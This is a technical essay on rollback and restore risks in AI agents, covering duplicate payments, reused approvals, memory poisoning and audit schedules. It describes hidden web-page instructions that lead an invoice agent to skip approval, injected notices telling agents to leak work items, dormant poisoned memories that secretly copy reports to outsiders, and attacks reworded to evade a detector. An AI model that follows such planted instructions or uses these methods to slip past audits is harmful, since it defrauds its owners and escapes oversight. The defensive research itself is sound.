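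The researchers tested the attack with Claude Code running the model Qwen3-32B and simulated outside services, including a bank that checks for repeated reference numbers. All ten trials with a restore produced a duplicate action, and none of the ten without a restore did. Because the samples are so small, the true rate could be as low as 69% with a restore and as high as 31% without one, at the 95% confidence level. The restore still very probably caused the duplicates, but the test provides little evidence of how often real services would accept such a retry.

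### Reusing a spent approval

An employee who rewinds an agent can also restore an approval that the agent has already used. Suppose the agent gets a single-use token from a manager to delete customer Alice's data, and uses it to do so. The employee then rewinds the agent and tells it to use the same token to delete Bob's data.

A server that checks only a token's signature will accept a used token again, because use doesn't change the signature. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, such a server accepted the reused token in both of two trials, while a server that kept a list of used tokens rejected every attempt. Two trials are very few, but the first server's response shouldn't vary, because a signature check has no random element. The main uncertainty is whether another agent would present the token.

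The server therefore has to record that a token has been used, and the token should also specify whose data it covers. The list of used tokens also needs protection from rollback. Zheng and colleagues cite a bug report for HashiCorp Vault, a program that stores secrets, in which a single-use token reappeared after someone restored the database from a snapshot.

Checking the list and marking the token as used must also happen in one indivisible step, or two simultaneous requests could both find it unused. *Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026), a study of how five agent frameworks resume, found this fault in LangGraph's handling of approvals. When 16 processes resumed the same paused approval at once, the approved action ran 16 times. This happened in all ten repetitions, with both SQLite and PostgreSQL.

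LangGraph doesn't durably mark an approval as used until the step it permits has finished. If that step waits several seconds for a model, every resume request that arrives in the meantime also succeeds. Khan fixed this with an add-on that claims the approval in the shared database before the step starts, so one process continues and the others get an error.

### Two payments under one approval

Wu and colleagues attacked a LangGraph invoice workflow in which one node submits the payment and fetches the receipt. LangGraph saves a checkpoint only after the whole node has finished.

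1. The user approves the invoice, and LangGraph saves a checkpoint with the payment approved but not yet made.
2. The node submits the payment, and a trustworthy payment service carries it out.
3. The node requests the receipt from a service that the attacker controls. The service returns an error, so the node fails and LangGraph saves no new checkpoint.
4. LangGraph resumes from the checkpoint and runs the node again. The request has no stable identifier, so the payment service pays a second time.

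Fetching the receipt in a separate node would make the attack harder to time, but a crash between the payment and the next checkpoint would still cause a second payment. Khan killed LangGraph after each of the five writes in a two-step run, and the restarted run repeated completed work after each of the first four. LangGraph did not repeat completed steps after an ordinary pause for approval, so a developer who tests only pauses would miss the problem.

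### Why changing the order does not help

An agent can record an action before or after performing it. Wu and colleagues tested both orders on 96 workflows (30 payments, 31 messages and 35 changes to resources). They caused a failure between the two operations, then resumed from the latest checkpoint. Errors occurred in 90 workflows when the agent acted first and in 93 when it recorded first, with similar rates for all three types of action. The rates are high because the researchers placed every failure at the worst possible moment, so they don't show how often an ordinary crash would cause an error.

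An agent can record a payment on its disk before or after the bank makes it, but neither order works, because no single operation both writes the record and makes the payment.

If the agent pays before recording the payment, then (b, w) = (0, 0) after a crash just before the payment and (0, 1) after a crash just after it. The restarted program reads b = 0 in both cases. If it pays, it makes a duplicate payment in the second case, and if it doesn't, the invoice stays unpaid in the first. If the agent records first, a crash just before or just after the payment gives (1, 0) or (1, 1), so the program reads b = 1 in both cases.

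As with a rolled-back disk, the agent's own storage doesn't contain the information it needs. A program that crashes after incrementing a counter but before writing to disk can read the counter afterwards, but a mail server may give the agent no way to check whether a message was sent.

### Keys that stay the same on a retry

An idempotency key is a label that a client attaches to a request so that the service can recognise repeats. The service stores the key with its response. If the same key arrives again, the service returns the stored response without repeating the action.

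The key must be the same after a restore, so the model should not invent it. Ordinary program code can derive it from the task, for example as

key = H("invoice 1174" ‖ "pay").

A restored agent working on invoice 1174 then sends the same key whatever the model writes. The program could also generate a random key, provided it saves the key in a checkpoint before sending the request. Either way, each separate payment needs its own key. If the program derived the key from only the supplier and the amount, the bank would treat next month's invoice for the same amount as a retry and not pay it.

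The service must support such keys, and it must check and store them in one step. It should also reject a known key that arrives with a different amount or recipient, since the agent may have made a different decision or misread the invoice. It must keep keys for as long as anyone might restore an old checkpoint. If a bank deletes them after a day, restoring a week-old checkpoint can still cause a second payment.

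### An effect log, and the choice between retry and fork

If a service doesn't support idempotency keys, the system can keep its own log of external actions, outside the state that a restore replaces. Zheng and colleagues propose a defence called ACRFence, which records each irreversible tool call with its arguments and the branch of the conversation it came from. After a restore, a second language model compares each new call with the log.

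If the new call differs from an earlier one only in details such as a reference number, ACRFence returns the recorded response without contacting the service. If the recipient or another important field has changed, it blocks the call until someone explicitly starts a new branch. ACRFence also gives a warning before the agent presents a spent credential.

Zheng and colleagues did not implement ACRFence, so its error rate is unknown, and they acknowledge that an attacker might deceive the model that makes the comparison. A log has the same ordering problem as a checkpoint, because the agent can crash between making a payment and logging its result. If the log also records each intended action before the call, as LogAct's does, an intention without a result shows which action's outcome needs to be checked.

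The explicit branch matters because a retry and a fork can look identical. Suppose a user approves a payment, and a second "approve" then arrives for the same checkpoint. It may be a network duplicate, which should do nothing, or a request for a second branch with its own payment. Khan proves that no program can handle both cases correctly if nothing in the request distinguishes them. The program receives the same input in both cases, so it pays with the same probability p in each. It handles the duplicate correctly with probability 1 − p and the fork with probability p, and at least one of these probabilities is at most one half.

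LangGraph mishandles some forks that resume a checkpoint with a different answer. Khan answered an approval request one way, then resumed the same checkpoint with the opposite answer, and LangGraph returned the outcome of the first answer. In one run with a real model, a user edited a decision, but LangGraph repeated the original action with the old value. The fault appeared in all 80 runs of a larger test with two Claude models.

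### Asking the service what happened

When the log doesn't show an action's outcome, the restored agent can check with the service before it continues, which is called reconciliation. For each intention without a result, the agent looks up the action by its reference number or key. It records the result if the service carried out the action and resends the request if it did not. In the cloud example, the agent could list all credentials created since the checkpoint and revoke any that don't appear in its records.

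To check whether an action already happened before the restore, the agent needs a service that lets it search past actions and returns up-to-date results. A delayed payment request can still arrive after a search has correctly found no payment, so the retry should use the same idempotency key as the original. If the service offers neither keys nor a search, as is common with email, the system must either ask a person or risk duplicating or omitting the action. A duplicate is harmless for a status report but usually harmful for a transfer.

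### Holding back what cannot be undone

*Atomix* and *Cordon* group an agent's actions into transactions that take effect either completely or not at all, as far as outside services allow. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) sorts actions by whether the system can undo them. It makes a refundable hotel booking immediately and cancels it if the task fails. It holds an email until the transaction commits and meanwhile reports it to the agent as queued. Before committing, it checks that no more actions can join the transaction and that earlier work on the same resources has finished.

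The researchers tested workflows that fail before completion and so should not send their email. They ran 100 trials for each of five causes of failure, including a tool error and a timeout.

| Method | Invalid emails sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Reverse completed steps afterwards | 400 |
| Restore a checkpoint and retry | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix with the email tool wrongly classified | 300 |

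Each method also sent all 500 emails it should have sent. The experiment is closer to five tests than to 500, because restoring a checkpoint, for example, failed in every trial for two of the causes and in none for the other three. Two older techniques also sent no invalid emails, but needed more code for each tool. The last row shows how much Atomix depends on developers classifying their tools correctly.

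Holding an email back prevents a premature send, but Atomix must eventually send the email and record that it did so, and it can crash between the two steps. It has a mechanism to prevent duplicates within a single process, but Mohammadi and colleagues checked this only with unit tests, and they don't claim that every action happens exactly once despite crashes. Atomix also can't make two irreversible actions succeed or fail together. If it sends an email and the bank transfer that follows fails, it can only report what happened.

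*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar design in which file changes go to a temporary copy and external actions wait in an outbox. Before releasing anything, Cordon checks the whole task, including which earlier results influenced each action. In the paper's tests, it stopped all 45 risky workflows before they did any harm, while adapters based on existing defences stopped 14. These workflows tested for policy violations such as leaked secrets, not for duplicate actions.

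After a crash, Cordon resends an action it has already dispatched only if it has evidence that the first attempt did not complete. Without that evidence, it marks the action for audit or compensation. Cordon therefore risks a missing payment to avoid a double one, whereas LangGraph's retry in the invoice attack risks paying twice. Cordon's protection covers only tools whose calls pass through it and whose effects it can observe.

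### Deciding whether a restore is safe

*DART* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers agents that restore one failed subtask and keep the rest of their work. In its example, one subtask proposes meeting times and another sends calendar invitations. The system then detects that the first subtask used outdated calendars. If it reruns only that subtask, the new proposed times may not include the one in the invitations.

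DART permits a local restore only if it can identify the failed subtask, no completed later work has used that subtask's output, and the restore doesn't cross an action the developer marked as irreversible. People have to define and review these boundaries in advance. If any check fails, DART reruns the whole task, which Yang and colleagues call always safe. A full rerun may be safe for the agent's internal consistency, but it would send a second set of invitations unless something else prevents it.

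Khan sets out requirements that a developer can test a framework against. For example, no external action may happen twice on the same branch, one approval may permit only one continuation, and the same saved log must always lead to the same recovery decision. Khan used automated tools to prove that a reference design meets the requirements, but neither the requirements nor the design controls what a bank does with a request.

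In a test of CrewAI 1.15.2, a workflow completed its first step and failed in the second. Restoring the checkpoint ran the first step again, although CrewAI's documentation says that completed work does not run again. CrewAI had rebuilt the workflow's state from its initial values, so a counter in that state ended at 11, the correct value for a single run. Only a separate log of external actions showed the duplicate. If the first step had charged a customer's card, inspecting the agent's state would not have revealed the second charge. Khan had not released the test code when the paper appeared, so other researchers could not yet repeat these results.

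### One snapshot, the same random numbers twice

Restoring a full memory snapshot can also make two requests identical when they should differ. Programs usually get random values from a generator, which computes each value from an internal state and then updates that state. The snapshot includes the generator's state, so two sandboxes started from one E2B snapshot may produce the same "random" values until their generators receive new randomness. Wu and colleagues cite *When Good Randomness Goes Bad* (2010), which examines this weakness in virtual machines.

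If the two copies pay different invoices but generate the same reference number, the bank may mistake the second payment for a retry of the first and not make it. This is the reverse of what happened with the $500 transfer.

Repeated values can also reveal a signing key. In the common signature scheme ECDSA, a signer with private key x draws a random number k for each message. The signature consists of r, which depends only on k, and

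s = k⁻¹(h + rx) mod n,

where h is the message's digest and n is a public constant. If two copies sign different messages with the same k, anyone who sees both signatures can compute

k = (h₁ − h₂)/(s₁ − s₂) mod n, and then x = (s₁k − h₁)/r mod n.

A repeated nonce can defeat the freshness check. Suppose a program sends nonce N with a request for the ledger's newest entry, and the operator records the signed answer, which contains the entry for version 41. The agent later commits version 42. The operator then restores a memory snapshot from just before the program generated the nonce. If the program generates N again, the operator can replay the recorded answer, and the program accepts version 41 as the latest.

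A restored program should obtain new randomness before it does anything else. Some virtual machine hosts give each restored copy a new ID, and recent versions of Linux respond by refreshing the operating system's random number generator. A program with its own generator still has to detect the restore itself. Signature schemes that compute k, the secret number used in each signature, from the message and the private key avoid the key leak caused by reusing k for different messages.

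But some values should be kept rather than regenerated. Memoir deliberately saves the random number generator's seed so that a repeated execution gives the same result. A retry of the $500 transfer should likewise reuse the old reference number, but a fork that pays a different invoice needs a new one.

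## Audits and how long a compromise can stay undetected

Suppose the invoice agent reads a supplier's web page, and a sentence hidden there leads it to write a note that this supplier's invoices need no approval. At the end of the query, the agent commits the note as part of version 43, which is now the latest state and so passes every later freshness check. The agent may follow the note for months, until somebody reviews the content. The detection delay, the time from a compromise to its discovery, depends in this case on how often somebody reviews the content and how much they miss.

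Jin and colleagues tested ElephantAgent with an attacker who ran the service that published a software package's release advisory. The attacker added a notice to the advisory with an instruction for the agent to copy its current work item into its next request. Each session produced five state changes, and ElephantAgent committed all of them, including the third, which brought the notice into the transcript. The owner can return the agent to an earlier state, and ElephantAgent verifies that this state is genuine. But if the first bad change went unnoticed for a long time, the last good state is old too. Jin and colleagues therefore say that recovery to a recent state may require periodic audits.

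### Measuring often and collecting less often

Carpent, Rattanavipanon and Tsudik (2017), in *ERASMUS*, studied a similar problem in unattended devices such as sensors. At scheduled times t, the device hashes its own memory and stores

M_t = (t, H(mem_t), MAC_K(t, H(mem_t))),

where MAC_K is a keyed hash that only protected code on the device and the verifier can compute. The verifier occasionally collects the stored measurements and compares the digests with those of the correct software. Malware can delete or alter stored measurements but can't forge them, so a missing or damaged one is itself a warning.

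The timestamps must come from a clock that malware can't change. Otherwise, malware could delete the measurement that recorded its presence, turn the clock back and leave the device. The device would then take a clean measurement for the same time.

Let T_M be the time between measurements and T_C the time between collections. In the worst case, the compromise begins just after a measurement, so almost T_M passes before the next one records it. If the verifier made a collection just before that measurement, almost T_C passes before the next collection. It follows from these definitions that the delay can approach

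T_M + T_C.

With hourly measurements and daily collections, the longest detection delay is 25 hours. If the two schedules are unrelated, the mean delay is 12.5 hours. The verifier can reduce the worst case to 24 hours by always collecting right after a measurement. The device also needs room for at least 24 measurements, because it overwrites the oldest when its storage is full.

ElephantAgent's ledger works like a series of measurements, one per query, and an audit corresponds to a collection. A sensor's verifier knows which digest to expect, but nobody knows in advance what an agent's memory should contain. An auditor can use the ledger to confirm that the history is complete and in order, but still has to read the content and judge it. On one of the boards that Carpent and colleagues tested, measuring 10 megabytes took 286 milliseconds and answering a collection request took 0.015 milliseconds.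 For an agent, by contrast, hashing takes little compute and most of the effort goes into the audit.

### Compromises that come and go

Malware may leave before anyone looks. If it stays for a time d and arrives at a random moment, the chance that at least one measurement falls within its stay is

min(1, d/T_M).

Hourly measurements have a 17% chance of catching an attacker's ten-minute visit. A verifier who examined only the device's present state, once a day, would have a 0.7% chance. If the attacker makes ten such visits at unrelated times, hourly measurements have an 84% chance of catching at least one.

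An attacker who knows the schedule can arrive just after one measurement and leave before the next without being detected. *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (De Oliveira Nunes, Jakkamsetti and colleagues, 2020) describes this as a gap between the time of check and the time of use. If measurements happen only when the verifier requests them, malware can erase itself when a request arrives, so the attacker doesn't need to know the schedule.

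Carpent and colleagues suggest irregular intervals, which the device computes from its secret key and keeps within set limits. The lower limit matters. If intervals vary between 30 and 90 minutes, malware that arrives right after a measurement and leaves within 30 minutes is still safe. Exponentially distributed intervals have no such safe period, because the expected wait for the next measurement is the same at every moment. If their mean is T_M, they catch a visit of length d with probability

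1 − e^(−d/T_M),

whenever it begins. For the ten-minute visit and a mean of one hour, this is 15%, only slightly less than the 17% for regular measurements and an attacker who arrives at random. The disadvantage is that some gaps are long. About 5% exceed three hours.

Catching every visit requires measurements more frequent than the fastest possible visit. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues estimated what this would cost a small processor. They assumed that malware needs a million clock cycles to arrive, do its work and erase itself. Measuring 4 kilobytes of program memory takes 3.6 million cycles, about half a second. The device's ordinary program can run for less than a million cycles between measurements, so its share of the processor's time is below

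10⁶ / (10⁶ + 3.6 × 10⁶) = 21.74%.

Faster malware would reduce this share further. Random intervals don't help, because even the longest one would have to be shorter than the visit.

An alternative called RATA adds a small piece of hardware that records the time of the latest write to program memory. Software cannot change this record, and the attestation includes it. Erasing a program is also a write, so malware that removes itself updates the record. The verifier checks whether the latest write came after the last update it authorised, so a single attestation covers the whole period since that update. A second version needs no clock. After a write, it stores the random challenge from the next authenticated attestation request, so the verifier can tell which two requests the write fell between.

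An agent's transcript changes with every query, so the time of its latest change doesn't help an auditor. Checking that time would work better for files that seldom change. If AGENTS.md last changed on Tuesday at 14:03 but its owner last edited it in March, the owner knows something is wrong without reading the file. For the rest of the agent's memory, an auditor needs a record of every change.

### The present state or the whole history

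Suppose the hidden sentence is an instruction for the invoice agent to approve one invoice and then delete the note. Version 43 contains the note, and version 44 doesn't. An auditor who reads only the current notes on Friday finds nothing wrong, but one who reads the history finds the note in version 43. Any change that passes through a commit can be found this way, however briefly it lasted, so the attacker gains nothing by knowing when the next audit will be. Audits of a complete history can therefore follow a regular schedule.

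The ledger contains only digests, so the auditor also needs the saved snapshots. Before releasing a record to the auditor, ElephantAgent checks the ledger's receipt and compares the snapshot with the recorded digest, since a doctored record could mislead the audit. If an agent saved only every fifteenth state, the ledger would prove that the fourteen states in between existed but not show what they contained. An append-only transcript would supply most of the missing content, but a note that the agent wrote and deleted between snapshots might appear only as a tool call.

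History also helps when the malicious text is gone but its effect remains. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) describes sleeper memory poisoning, in which outside content causes an assistant to store a made-up fact about its user. Later sessions retrieve the fact after the original content has left the context. The attack induced such memory writes in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The false fact may look like any other preference in a list of current memories, but an auditor with the history has reason to question it, because it follows a document the assistant read and not anything the user wrote.

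### The mean delay when audits can miss

An auditor can read a history and still miss what is wrong with it. Suppose a compromise is permanent, audits take place every T hours, and each audit independently finds it with probability p. Confirming the finding and stopping the agent then takes another L hours.

A compromise that begins at a random time waits T/2 on average for the first audit. The expected number of failed audits before the first success is 1/p − 1, and each failure adds T. The mean time until the compromise is found and stopped is therefore

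T/2 + T(1/p − 1) + L = T(1/p − 1/2) + L.

With T = 24 hours, p = 0.8 and L = 2 hours, the mean is 24 × 0.75 + 2 = 20 hours. If the invoice agent makes a payment every ten minutes, it makes about 120 payments in that time. The table shows how the mean changes with the interval and the auditor, with L fixed at 2 hours.

| Chance that one audit finds the compromise | Audit every 24 hours | Audit every 6 hours |
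|---|---|---|
| 20% | 110 hours | 29 hours |
| 50% | 38 hours | 11 hours |
| 80% | 20 hours | 6.5 hours |
| 100% | 14 hours | 5 hours |

Improving a weak auditor helps a lot, but once p reaches 80%, more frequent audits help more than a perfect auditor would. With six-hour audits and a good auditor, L makes up about a third of the delay, so it may be worth letting the system suspend payments automatically when an audit raises an alarm.

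The mean also doesn't show how long detection can take. The chance that a compromise goes undetected through n audits is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.8, this is 20% after one audit and 0.8% after three, so a detection time that holds in 99% of cases would be 74 hours rather than the mean of 20.

Randomly timed audits take longer on average to find a lasting compromise than evenly spaced ones. With exponentially distributed intervals, the expected wait for the first audit is T instead of T/2, and the mean detection time becomes T/p + L, or 32 hours in the example. Random timing is worth the added delay only if the auditor can't see the history.

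### Compromises that no audit finds

The formula depends on the strong assumption that audits are independent. A second audit by the same model with the same instructions may well miss whatever the first one missed.

Two auditors can have the same detection rate in a single audit but leave compromises undetected for very different lengths of time. For example, one auditor might have an independent 80% chance of finding each compromise at every audit, while another always finds the same 80% of compromises and never finds the rest. In a single test on a hundred compromises, both would find about eighty. After a month of daily audits, the first would almost certainly have found them all, while the second would still miss 20%.

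More generally, let b be the share of compromises that the auditor can never find, and p the chance per audit of finding each of the others. After n audits, the share still undetected is

b + (1 − b)(1 − p)ⁿ,

which approaches b as n increases. If b is greater than zero, the mean delay is infinite, and no audit interval can bound it. Auditing the same compromise several times would show whether repeated attempts help. Using different kinds of auditor can reduce b, but only if they have different blind spots.

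*Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (Leong, 2026) examines a blind spot of the second kind. Its detector reads an agent's log of tool calls and looks for a memory lookup followed by an outgoing message. Some agents look up memories by calling a tool, which leaves an entry in the log. In others, the framework selects relevant memories and inserts them into the prompt without a tool call. In one comparison, the detector flagged all 39 attacks on the first type of agent and none of the 57 on the second. Repeating the audit can't change this, because the lookup is not in the log. The log would have to include the framework's own lookups, which Leong notes existing monitoring tools can record.

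The same detector flagged all 60 harmless runs in that comparison, since agents often look up an address before sending an ordinary email. Across 13 models, its false alarm rate was between 24.7% and 57.6%. If 1% of runs were attacks, at most 3.85% of its alarms would be genuine. In the preprint, Leong withdraws an earlier version's recommendation to use the detector as a first filter.

Even a low false alarm rate can be a burden. If a company audits a thousand agents every day and the auditor wrongly flags 1% of them, somebody has to examine ten false alarms a day. A backlog of alarms increases L, and people who see mostly false alarms may begin to dismiss the real ones.

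### How well a language model audits

Jin and colleagues gave the recorded history to GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI language model. They asked whether any retrieved content contained a directive that departed from the agent's intended instructions and, if so, at which step it first appeared. The model identified the correct step in all ten sessions with the injected notice and flagged nothing in ten clean sessions. It also identified the correct step in all ten trials in which the host had added the notice to a cached file.

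These results are encouraging but don't establish a value for p. With samples of ten, the true detection rate could again be as low as 69%, and the false alarm rate as high as 31%. The narrow range of attacks is a greater weakness than the sample size, because every injection was the same kind of notice, placed at the third of five steps. An agent that has worked for months has a far longer history, which might not fit into one audit.

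The auditor is told to look for directives, so it may also miss a false fact inserted by an attacker, such as a new bank account for a supplier. Because the auditor is itself a language model reading the attacker's text, an injection might also contain a message for it.

Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, built a benchmark that includes harder cases. Its 1,227 cases fall into three levels:

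- One record is openly harmful, such as a false claim that the company's servers have moved to an address the attacker controls.
- Several harmless-looking records are harmful together. The attacker first mentions that there are two environments, later that the new one is faster, and later still gives its address.
- One record stays inactive until a certain situation arises. For example, it tells the agent to send a blind copy of each end-of-month financial report to an outside address.

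Ten language models with no defence followed the poisoned memory in 55% to 67% of cases. Checking records as they were written substantially reduced first-level attacks but did not reliably stop the other two levels. A check that sees one record at a time must either accept the harmless-looking fragments or reject a lot of legitimate information.

A later audit can read all three fragments together, but only if it examines the whole memory. An auditor that saves effort by reading only what has changed since yesterday sees one fragment a day, much as a check at the time of writing does.

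An audit can catch a dormant record before it does any harm. *MemoryDojo* (2026) models an agent's work as a sequence of sessions, each of which retrieves from the memory the previous one left, and defines a test ψ that equals 1 in any session that carries out the attacker's aim. If the poison enters in session t₀ and ψ first equals 1 in session t₁, every audit between the two is a chance to prevent the harm. A record planted on the first of the month for the end-of-month report faces about thirty daily audits. If the audits are independent and each finds the record with probability p, then even with p = 0.2 the chance that at least one finds it is above 99%. An auditor that tests the memory by running ordinary queries would probably miss it all thirty times, because the record has no effect until somebody asks for the report.

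Attackers are developing several such methods. *DriftGuard* (2026), which presents a system for detecting when memories distort an agent's behaviour, reviews attacks that activate only on sensitive topics, disguise malicious records as technical facts, or combine harmless fragments. Results on plainly worded injections are weak evidence of p for these attacks.

Reading the model's internal activity may be a useful addition to auditing text, because the two methods could miss different compromises. In *Hidden in Memory*, the best probe of this activity scored an injected example above a clean one in 93% to 99% of comparisons. Applying a probe from one model to another lowered this to between 74% and 85%, even after the researchers aligned the two models' internal signals. Most customers of a hosted model can't inspect its internal activity.

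### Audits that start from a harmful action

According to Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *MemAudit*, people often discover an agent's harmful behaviour only after deployment, through strange actions, unexpected logs or user reports. They then have to find out which of many memories caused it. MemAudit does this by repeating the harmful query without one of the memories that the agent had retrieved. If h measures how harmful an answer is, the influence of memory m is

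h(original answer) − h(answer without m).

MemAudit repeats this for each retrieved memory. It also gives every memory a second score for how strongly it contradicts other memories on similar subjects. It then adds the two scores, weighted 0.6 and 0.4, and removes the memories with the highest totals.

Tan and colleagues tested it on MINJA, the attack that plants false records through ordinary queries, with 15% to 20% of the stored memories poisoned. The table shows how often the attack succeeded before the removal, after the removal, and after removing the same number of memories at random instead.

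| Task | Model | Before | After random removal | After MemAudit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | GPT-4o | 70.0% | 74.0% | 0% |
| Question answering | GPT-4o-mini | 50.0% | 49.0% | 0% |
| Question answering | DeepSeek | 70.0% | 70.0% | 10.0% |
| Multi-step reasoning | GPT-4o | 83.3% | 87.3% | 0% |
| Multi-step reasoning | GPT-4o-mini | 80.0% | 82.2% | 0% |
| Multi-step reasoning | DeepSeek | 80.0% | 77.7% | 0% |

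In the question-answering task, any wrong answer counted as a successful attack, so an attack success rate of 0% also means enough good memories remained to answer every question. But Tan and colleagues measured the result on the same tasks they had used to find the harmful memories, so a poisoned record that affects only other queries could have survived.

Removing one memory at a time has a further weakness. If the attacker planted two copies of a false record and either is enough, removing one changes nothing, so both appear to have no influence. Gao and colleagues measure such interactions by also removing pairs. Let Δᵢ and Δⱼ be the changes in the answer when memory i or memory j is missing, and Δᵢⱼ the change when both are. The interaction is

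Ω = Δᵢ + Δⱼ − Δᵢⱼ.

With changes scored as 0 or 1, two fragments that are both necessary give 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, and two interchangeable copies give 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. Testing pairs reveals both patterns but takes many more runs, since ten retrieved memories have 10 single removals and 45 pairs. MemAudit's contradiction score may find some of the copies without pair testing, though Tan and colleagues report that the method is limited when poisoned memories are dense.

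MemAudit reduces the formula's L term, the time from noticing a problem to ending it. It doesn't shorten the time before anybody notices, because it needs a harmful event to start from. A secret copy of a monthly report, for example, may never cause a complaint that would prompt an audit.

### Comparing memories with what happened

Some false memories concern the agent's own past actions, and an auditor can check these without judging their wording. The FARMA attack adds an entry saying that the agent has already validated a source, so the agent skips the validation. FARMA's designers also proposed a defence, SENTINEL, which searches for suspicious phrases and numbers. Rahman and Kim (2026), in *Proof-of-Execution Memory*, reworded the false entries by hand to avoid detection by SENTINEL. On GPT-4o, the reworded attack succeeded in all 300 trials with SENTINEL and in 295 of 300 without a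 defence. In a separate test, a language model wrote the entries, and 77% of them worked on GPT-4o with or without SENTINEL. SENTINEL also blocked 33% to 50% of legitimate operations.

Rahman and Kim's own system keeps a separate log of the safety steps completed by the agent's trusted code. Before the agent skips a step, the system looks for a matching entry and performs the step if it finds none. Rewording an attack does not help against this check, and none of the 300 reworded attacks on each of the three models succeeded. The check rejected no legitimate skips. Rolling back the log would gain an attacker little, because an older copy contains fewer completed steps and the agent would repeat some of them.

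An auditor could use the same approach for other claims. A note that the owner approved a supplier in March should match a message from the owner that month. For such claims, p depends on how complete the independent record is and no longer on the auditor's ability to spot a suspicious sentence. But Rahman and Kim stress that their system protects only decisions a developer has connected to it, and many memories, such as a preference or a summary of a web page, have no matching event to look up.

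### Resets that need no detection

An owner can also limit how long a compromise lasts, even one that audits miss, by regularly resetting the agent's memory to an approved initial state. With a reset every R days, poison that enters once stays for at most R days, or R/2 on average if it enters at a random time. Weekly resets would remove most poisoned records that stay dormant until the end of the month, but not those planted after the month's last reset.

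Attackers can return, however. FlipIt, a game that van Dijk, Juels and colleagues designed to model stealthy takeovers, describes this contest. Two players compete for one resource. Either can take control at any time by paying for a move, and neither sees who is in control until moving. Suppose the owner resets the agent every R days and the attacker poisons it every A days, with no relation between the two schedules. If R is at most A, the attacker moves in a fraction R/A of the intervals between resets and then keeps control for half an interval on average. The attacker's share of the time is therefore

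R/(2A).

With daily resets and an attack every three days, the agent is under the attacker's influence one sixth of the time. With weekly resets, attacks are more frequent than resets, and the share becomes 1 − A/(2R), or 79%, where A is the time between attacks and R is the time between resets.

An attacker who learns the reset time can keep control almost permanently by moving once, immediately after each reset. Random reset times make this harder, but the attacker may not need to know the time. If the invoice agent reads the supplier's web page every morning, a reset at midnight gives it clean notes for only a few hours before it reads the hidden sentence again.

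Resets also discard whatever the agent has legitimately learned, so they suit agents that do many short tasks better than those that work on one project for months. Before each reset, the system should save the old state where the agent can't access it, for a later audit. Otherwise the reset deletes the evidence of a compromise, and the owner may never learn, for example, that the agent paid invoices it should have refused.

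The owner has to update the approved state whenever a permission changes, or keep permissions in a separate component that resets don't change. Otherwise, a reset can restore a permission the owner has withdrawn. For example, if the owner approved the state in January and withdrew a payment permission in March, every reset after March restores that permission. The freshness check accepts it because the reset is an authorised rollback.

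## Returning to an earlier state on purpose

Suppose the invoice agent has reached version 90 when an audit finds the hidden sentence from the supplier's web page. The sentence first appears in version 43, so the owner wants to go back to version 42. The freshness check rejects version 42 because its number is lower than the anchor's. That would be right if an attacker were restoring the old version, but here it blocks the owner's repair.

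The owner can get around the check by committing the content of version 42 as version 91, which a counter or ledger accepts like any other update. But a plain counter neither helps the owner find a trustworthy copy of version 42 nor records that version 91 was a deliberate return to older content. Burke and colleagues designed their system, Rebound, to do both.

### An old list with a valid seal

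An administrator usually picks the state to restore from a list of snapshots. The list is often on the same storage as the snapshots, and the operator may control that storage. If the system seals the list whenever it adds a snapshot, the owner can open the list, pick the newest entry from before a compromise, and check that snapshot against the seal made when it was added.

This check can't require the counter's current value, 90, because every old snapshot has a lower number. The operator can therefore supply the list from when version 41 was the newest, along with the files of version 41, all with genuine seals. Because the list ends at 41, the owner assumes that 41 is the last clean state and commits its content as version 91. This puts the withdrawn payment rule back in force, and version 91 passes every later freshness check.

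Burke and colleagues call this a second-order rollback. The attacker rolls back only the list, which misleads the administrator into rolling back the system. An owner might notice that 49 versions are missing, but probably not if the list contains only a few named snapshots. The same attack can bring back a snapshot removed from the list because of a security flaw, since an older copy of the list still includes it.

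### One seal for the present and the past

In Rebound, every change has to pass through a reference monitor, a trusted service isolated from the application. The monitor maintains three append-only Merkle trees:

- a catalogue, which gives the digest of every version of every object, such as a file or a program
- a registry, which gives the object versions that belong to each named snapshot
- a log, which records each operation with its reason and, optionally, the identity of the person who ordered it

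If H_V, H_S and H_L are the roots of the catalogue, the registry and the log, the monitor computes

R = H(H_V ‖ H_S ‖ H_L)

and seals R together with the counter's value. The latest seal therefore covers the whole history and not only the current content. To return the invoice agent from version 90 to version 42, the monitor

1. logs the request, with the target, the person and the justification,
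2. looks up the snapshot in the registry and verifies the entry against the current R,
3. checks that the request has the necessary approvals and that nobody has withdrawn the snapshot,
4. verifies the old digests in the catalogue against the current R,
5. adds version 91 to the catalogue, with the digest of version 42 and a pointer to 42 as its origin,
6. logs the completion, seals the new root with the number 91, and raises the counter.

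The operator's old list fails in step 2 because its root is not part of the current R. If the machine crashes before the counter changes, version 90 remains current. But after a crash, the storage may contain several candidate states, or none that matches the counter. Burke and colleagues leave the choice to administrators and have not worked out rules for making it.

The monitor writes the log because auditors may not trust the application, which could leave out a rollback or list only some of the files it changed. The origin pointer also lets an auditor distinguish a deliberate return to version 42 from an update that happens to have the same content.

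### Making a version ineligible

An administrator who learns that version 30 contains a flaw can prune it. The monitor adds a tombstone, a record that the version is no longer eligible for rollback, and seals that record into the next root. The system may delete the content to save space only after the tombstone is sealed. Deleting the entry without a tombstone would leave no evidence of who removed it, and the monitor could not distinguish a pruned version from one that an attacker had hidden.

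Before each rollback, the monitor must confirm that no tombstone exists for the target. This is harder than confirming that an entry exists, because untrusted storage might withhold the tombstone. The monitor can detect this if it has a proof of absence or if it reads the whole tree and recomputes the root. Burke and colleagues' security analysis is informal.

Tombstones also have a narrower effect than an administrator might expect. Pruning a named snapshot doesn't withdraw the object versions in it, so a system that also permits rollbacks of individual objects needs further checks. And an object's tombstone identifies a version by its number, not its digest. If somebody has already returned from version 90 to version 42, creating version 91 with the same content, pruning 42 leaves 91 eligible. The administrator would have to prune such copies too, and can find them through the origin pointers.

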